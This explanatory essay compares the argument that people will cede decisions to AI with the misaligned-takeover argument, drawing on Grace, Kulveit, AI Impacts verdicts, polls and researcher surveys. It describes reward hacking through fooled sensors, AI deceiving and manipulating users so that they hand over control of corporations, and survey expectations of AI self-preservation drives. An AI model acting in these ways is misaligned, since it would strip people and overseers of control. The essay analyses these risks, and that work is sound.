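"Control" can mean that people make the decisions themselves, that they get the results they want, or that they can change course if they don't like the results. A driver who uses a route planner gives up some control over the decisions but gains control over the results. This is one way to understand Grace's point that control is not zero-sum.

Some things that give people control are limited, however. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities, even in a wealthy economy. They call this "absolute disempowerment". In the milder "relative" version, people might be richer than today but have less and less influence over what the economy produces.

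The absolute version is much easier to call bad. Kulveit and colleagues still regard the relative version as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends. Someone who cares mainly about how good the distant future could be might find it almost as bad as extinction, while someone who cares mainly about the people alive at the time might think it an improvement on the present. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a similar division among researchers, noting that Nyholm challenged the usual assumption in 2022 that having control is good and losing it is bad.

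If AI systems did shape the future, much would depend on how far their values differed from human ones. Grace argues that small differences may not be catastrophic. Humans disagree with each other, and probably still would after unlimited reflection, so human values cover a range. An AI system whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than having some other human in charge. She also thinks AI might learn human values quite accurately, since it can already learn what human faces look like well enough that the ones it generates almost never lack a nose.

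The two defenders of the takeover case accept that small differences between an AI system's values and yours can be harmless, but only if they are small for every possible future. If the system scores possible futures out of 100 and its scores never differ from yours by more than one point, the future it chooses can be at most two points worse than your favourite. This is because it can overrate its own choice by at most one point and underrate yours by at most one.

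Suppose instead that the system's scores match yours for every future except one, in which a fault in every camera and sensor makes things look perfect. If people trained the system by rewarding results that looked good to them, it might give this future 100 points when you would give it none. A system that searches for the highest score could then choose the one future it has scored wrongly.

The defenders think Grace's comparison with faces misses this problem. A system can produce realistic faces by imitating examples, but the image that a face detector scores highest may not be a face at all. This objection is especially relevant to the ceding argument, in which people delegate because AI decides better than they do, so imitating human decisions wouldn't be enough. But it is uncertain how often such errors would occur and whether people would catch them in time.

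AI systems might also behave well without sharing human values. Grace points out that particularly evil people rarely do anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests. Laws, wages and reputation restrain them and could also restrain AI systems with imperfect goals, though she expects this to work less well as the systems become more capable. These incentives also work only while people have something to offer or withhold. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would lose much of that bargaining power as AI took over their work, so the incentives would weaken as society came to depend on them more.

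## How does AI Impacts weigh this route against misaligned takeover?

AI Impacts has graded the two arguments side by side only in brief notes, where it favoured the takeover case. It wrote these "apparent status" notes in February 2023 for four arguments that malign AI agents will control the future.

### The February 2023 verdicts

| Argument | Verdict | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agents | The most suggestive, though not watertight | It predicts something so unlikely that it needs very strong support |
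| AI as a more intelligent "species" | Somewhat suggestive, but apparently not valid | Among animals, intelligence doesn't generally lead to dominance |
| Loss of control (the ceding argument) | Suggestive, but apparently not valid as stated | People don't generally lose power by owning far superior software |
| Loss of control through speed | Heuristically suggestive | The burden of proof is high, and the argument would apply to many technologies |

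An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. The verdict that the ceding argument is invalid therefore means that a step is missing, though the conclusion could still be true. The 2023 paragraph went straight from AI's speed and competence to a loss of control, but ordinary software can be fast and competent without causing a loss of control. The 2024 versions fill this gap by adding the step that humans will lose control if AI systems make most decisions. That makes the argument easier to assess, but the software example now counts against the truth of the new step.

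AI Impacts' doubts about takeover and speed concern how unlikely a catastrophe is before considering the arguments for it. It called the malign-agents scenario "plausible but not guaranteed", and thought its likelihood depended strongly on how likely someone thinks it is that any given risk could destroy the world. For example, if the arguments are 20 times as likely to look this convincing when the danger is real as when it isn't, someone who started at 0.1 per cent should move to about 2 per cent, while someone who started at 10 per cent should move to about 69 per cent.

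AI Impacts didn't raise this concern about the ceding argument. The argument might deserve a lower burden of proof, because groups of people have often lost influence, whereas nothing has ever destroyed humanity. But it would also be unprecedented for humanity as a whole to lose influence permanently.

AI Impacts treated ceding decisions to AI as one way for malign systems to get control, rather than as an alternative to takeover. Its July 2024 overview gave separate headings to AI that empowers bad people, AI that causes accidents and AI that makes competition more destructive, but still kept ceding under malign agents.

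### Separate arguments, overlapping dangers

A month later, Grace and Young made the ceding argument a separate entry on their list. They also replaced the verdicts with a few counterarguments under each entry. In a footnote, they warn that the arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence.

Readers can't add the two risks together, because the arguments may describe some of the same events. If someone gives takeover a 10 per cent chance and a disastrous ceding of control a 10 per cent chance, the total could be anywhere from 10 to 20 per cent. It would be 10 per cent if both arguments described exactly the same events, with misaligned systems gaining control because people hand them decisions.

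AI Impacts doesn't put a probability on any version of the ceding argument. The 80 per cent figure on the argument's page is Young's average confidence that the people quoted there would endorse the argument. The July 2024 overview cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, but that estimate covers every route to extinction.

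In September 2024, Grace named the three arguments that she and Young considered worst: that AI systems are powerful black boxes, that AI will have large impacts, and that it will intensify competition. The ceding argument wasn't among them, so they apparently thought it better than at least those three.

### The cited supporters

AI Impacts quotes three people it thinks probably endorse the ceding argument, but only Christiano clearly describes ceding. He wrote in 2014 that it becomes harder for humans to "directly control what happens" when machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. His claim doesn't depend on the machines having bad goals. The word "directly" leaves room for indirect control, such as the control a shareholder has over a company without ever having run it.

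The quotation from Cotra is her 2023 story of a child who inherits a company and can't tell honest managers from dishonest ones. She used it to illustrate a problem with AI systems' motives, which is that systems much smarter than their trainers may be hard to train with rewards, since a system could earn the rewards without having the trainers' interests at heart.

In 2024, AI researcher Richard Ngo described a scenario that combines the two routes, in which deceptive AI systems lead people to hand over decisions. He suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which can do a very wide range of tasks, might deceive people into believing they are safe to deploy widely. As personal assistants, they could manipulate users' emotions and give them biased information. People would delegate increasingly important work to them, including the design of better AI, until the systems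 effectively controlled large corporations.

Grace and Young also list Christiano and Cotra as supporters of the takeover case, and Ngo as a supporter of the argument about a more intelligent species. They note that someone can endorse one argument while finding another stronger, so the quotations don't show that any of the three thinks ceding decisions is the greater danger.

Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Either route could end in such a loss, but the short timescale fits a sudden takeover better than the slow change he described in 2014.

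### Is it a separate argument?

An AI researcher who replied to Grace and Young on the forum LessWrong called the ceding argument largely a "rehash" of the species argument. According to that argument, humans dominate other animals because of their superior mental abilities, so an AI "species" with still greater abilities will dominate humans. The critic considered takeover the core argument and agreed with it, but didn't expect the methods of 2024 to produce such systems in the foreseeable future.

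The criticism is fair to versions of the ceding argument in which AI systems take decisions from people by outwitting them. It is less fair to the four-step version, in which people choose to delegate decisions to AI, because gorillas never delegated theirs to humans. The species argument rests on a comparison with animals. Grace and Young question it by pointing out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't clearly dominate them. Even if the comparison fails, people might still delegate to AI because it does good work.

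One reader answered the critic with an example of how this could happen. A company's board might require the chief executive to consult an AI system. Each time the executive overruled the system and was wrong, shareholders would trust the system more. Shareholders who cared only about results would have little reason to protect the executive's role.

The critic also objected that nobody controls the future now, because humanity has so many conflicting incentives, and that well-designed AI might help people steer the future. This is a good challenge to the claim that delegation leads to loss of control. It is much less relevant to whether a more intelligent species would dominate, which suggests that the two arguments are different.

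### Grace's view in 2022 and 2023

Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", but she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. She called this her current guess, because she hadn't yet reviewed other people's arguments carefully.

Several of her doubts apply mainly to a rapid takeover. She argued that humans are powerful because societies share and accumulate knowledge, so a system somewhat smarter than one person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. This argument is weaker against a gradual loss of control, in which millions of AI systems could each take over a small share of the decisions.

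Grace thought a slower loss of control would also be easier to manage. She imagined a world where AI did a tiny share of all thinking at first, and most of it only after several decades. By then, people would have had a lot of practice dealing with AI systems that tried to gain power. The rapid gains that Jaffe and Sherburn measured suggest that people may get much less practice.

Katja Grace said in a 2023 interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, that her last rough calculation gave a 19 per cent chance of "the world being destroyed". She thought her estimate might have risen since, partly because people often fail to protect themselves. Before the Covid pandemic, for example, she would have expected everyone to start wearing effective masks almost immediately. She didn't divide her estimate between misaligned takeover and people ceding decisions to AI. It may also leave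 out futures in which people live comfortably but have no influence, which AI Impacts counts as existential catastrophes.

Grace also said she worried about confusing dangers that will definitely kill people soon with developments that are hard to imagine going well in the long term. She wondered whether capitalism might be one of the latter. The same caution applies to the ceding argument. We can't easily describe how a century of delegating to AI would end well, but people in 1800 would also have struggled to describe a good outcome for industrialisation.

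### Her 2026 essays

Grace came closer to comparing the two routes in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (April 2026), where she argued that two changes make AI more worrying than earlier technologies. She had presented these ideas in a 2023 talk.

One change is a glut of "cognitive labour", her term for useful thinking. Until recently, nearly all of it came from human brains, so it was expensive and slow to increase. AI turns thinking into an industrial product, a change like the one from gathering wild plants to farming. AI could also change who controls the thinking. Everyone is born with one brain's worth, and even people who sell much of it to an employer keep some to follow politics, negotiate and look after their own interests. If others can buy vast amounts of machine thinking, ordinary people may be unable to resist attempts to manipulate them.

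The other change is the arrival of "new guys". Grace uses "guy" in a gender-neutral sense to mean an agent, someone or something that acts to further its own goals. Until now, people could create important new agents only by having children, so the number couldn't rise very quickly and the newcomers had a lot in common with everyone else. AI agents can multiply much faster, and nobody knows very well what they value.

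The glut of cheap machine thinking has more in common with the ceding argument, because it gives people a reason to delegate and could leave them unable to defend their interests. The takeover argument relies on the new agents having unknown and possibly harmful goals.

Grace splits each of the two changes into two parts, an increase in scale and a change in who has control or what the newcomers are like. She thinks any one of these four developments would be a big deal, but probably not an extinction risk. A huge supply of thinking would even be "actively great" by itself. She worries about all four happening at once, because most of the new thinking would probably end up controlled by agents whose values don't lead to a good long-term future for humans.

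On this view, the ceding argument depends partly on the takeover case to show a risk of extinction, because AI that was merely cheap and competent would not be enough. Grace was writing about extinction and didn't say whether a glut of such AI might alone permanently deprive people of influence.

She was also more confident than in 2022 that companies would want agents. In the earlier essay, she thought people with AI tools might do important tasks almost as well as an AI agent, but in 2026 she described agents as "a lot more economically valuable" than tools that a person has to operate. If that is right, people have a stronger reason to delegate, and the systems they delegate to are more likely to have goals of their own.

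Two days later, Grace published *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026). She described an AI that deliberately kills everyone as an extreme case of using competence to get what it wants. People normally use their competence to earn money, invest it, form alliances and persuade others. Even if no extremely powerful AI wipes out humanity, she sees "every reason to expect ruin" as AI outcompetes people at all of these. If people lost only their jobs, the upheaval would be terrible but probably wouldn't lead to extinction. However, she finds it implausible that people would become unemployable and still do well in politics.

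Grace starts from the premises of the takeover case, though the result looks a lot like ceding: AI systems will be better than people at everything, will act independently, and won't have the right goals. She thinks their agendas could win "in one crushing step" or "in a trillion small familiar ways". For her, the main question is what goals the AI systems have. If people built AI that cared about them in the right way, they could lose their jobs without going extinct.

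She is more pessimistic in this essay than in her 2022 essay. There she thought AI systems might receive no wages and own no property, which would limit their power. In 2026 she expects them to outcompete people as investors, but she doesn't explain how they would come to control the capital.

Readers who discussed *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* on LessWrong disagreed about how much depends on AI systems' goals. One argued that even total unemployment wouldn't kill everyone, because if a single person owned all the AI systems, that person and their family would still have plenty to eat. The reader said that systems acting against their owner would be a separate danger. Another replied that no owner was likely to keep enough control, so people would survive only if AI cared at least slightly about what one of them wanted. This resembles the dispute over gradual disempowerment,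 where critics also expect human owners to stay in charge.

### The public poll

Grace and Young also tested the arguments on members of the American public. In 2024, AI Impacts polled about 570 people in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from one to five, and gave their estimate again. Across the poll, the average estimate was 24 per cent and the median 11 per cent.

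In the first round, Grace and Young printed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. They left the counterarguments out of the main round, where 20 per cent of participants raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent didn't change them. The average rise was about 1.3 per cent.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about people with bad values gaining power, AI helping to create dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast. The ceding argument came in the next group, with the takeover and species arguments. The argument from expert opinion did worst.

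Too few people read each argument to rank the middle group reliably. If Grace and Young divided the 500 people evenly among the 11 arguments, about 45 read each one. At the average rates, nine of them would have raised their estimates and seven would have lowered them, so the order could have changed if a few people had answered differently.

As a control, one of the 11 arguments was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, which is no reason to expect a catastrophe. It was among the worst at raising participants' estimates of the danger, but they rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

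Grace called the poll "small and scrappy" because she and Young had run it to satisfy their own curiosity, without careful analysis or error checking. Participants gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons with ranges, and changed their estimates more often when they used a slider. The poll is weak evidence about which arguments persuade people, and almost no evidence about which are correct.

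### Why the surveys of researchers can't settle it

AI Impacts has also run much larger surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest edition, from 2024, which covers the pace of progress and the likely effects of advanced AI.

The surveys' best-known risk figures can't be used to rank the two routes. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents, asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who thought extinction had a 4 per cent chance and disempowerment a 1 per cent chance would give the same answer as one who thought the reverse.

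Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately wouldn't distinguish the two routes, because each can lead to either outcome. Misaligned systems might seize power and leave people alive, and people who ceded control might later be unable to prevent their own extinction. Another version of the question asked about disasters caused by human inability to control AI, which could also mean either that AI systems had seized control or that people had given it away and couldn't get it back.

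The figures show that many researchers take the overall danger seriously. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the median probability researchers gave in 2023 for extinction or similar outcomes was 5 per cent under three wordings of the question and 10 per cent under a fourth. On the general question, the median was 5 per cent, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

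Other people can answer very differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a slightly altered version of the question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, though people who choose to attend such an event may already be unusually worried.

Researchers who want to compare the routes have to ask about causes as well. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models AI Impacts' general question word for word, then asked each model to pick the most likely main cause from four categories. The models answered five times at each of their reasoning settings. In 28 per cent of cases, a model's five answers at the same setting did not all name the same cause. A similar question for human researchers would be more useful, especially if it listed ceding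 decisions to AI as a separate cause.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, noted that there was little data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, and found two clusters of opinion, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Of all respondents, 37 per cent agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, while 51 per cent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

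These answers are more informative about takeover than about ceding decisions, because none of Field's nine statements concerned delegation. An expert who rejects the takeover case because they expect AI to remain a tool could still think people will let it make too many of their decisions.
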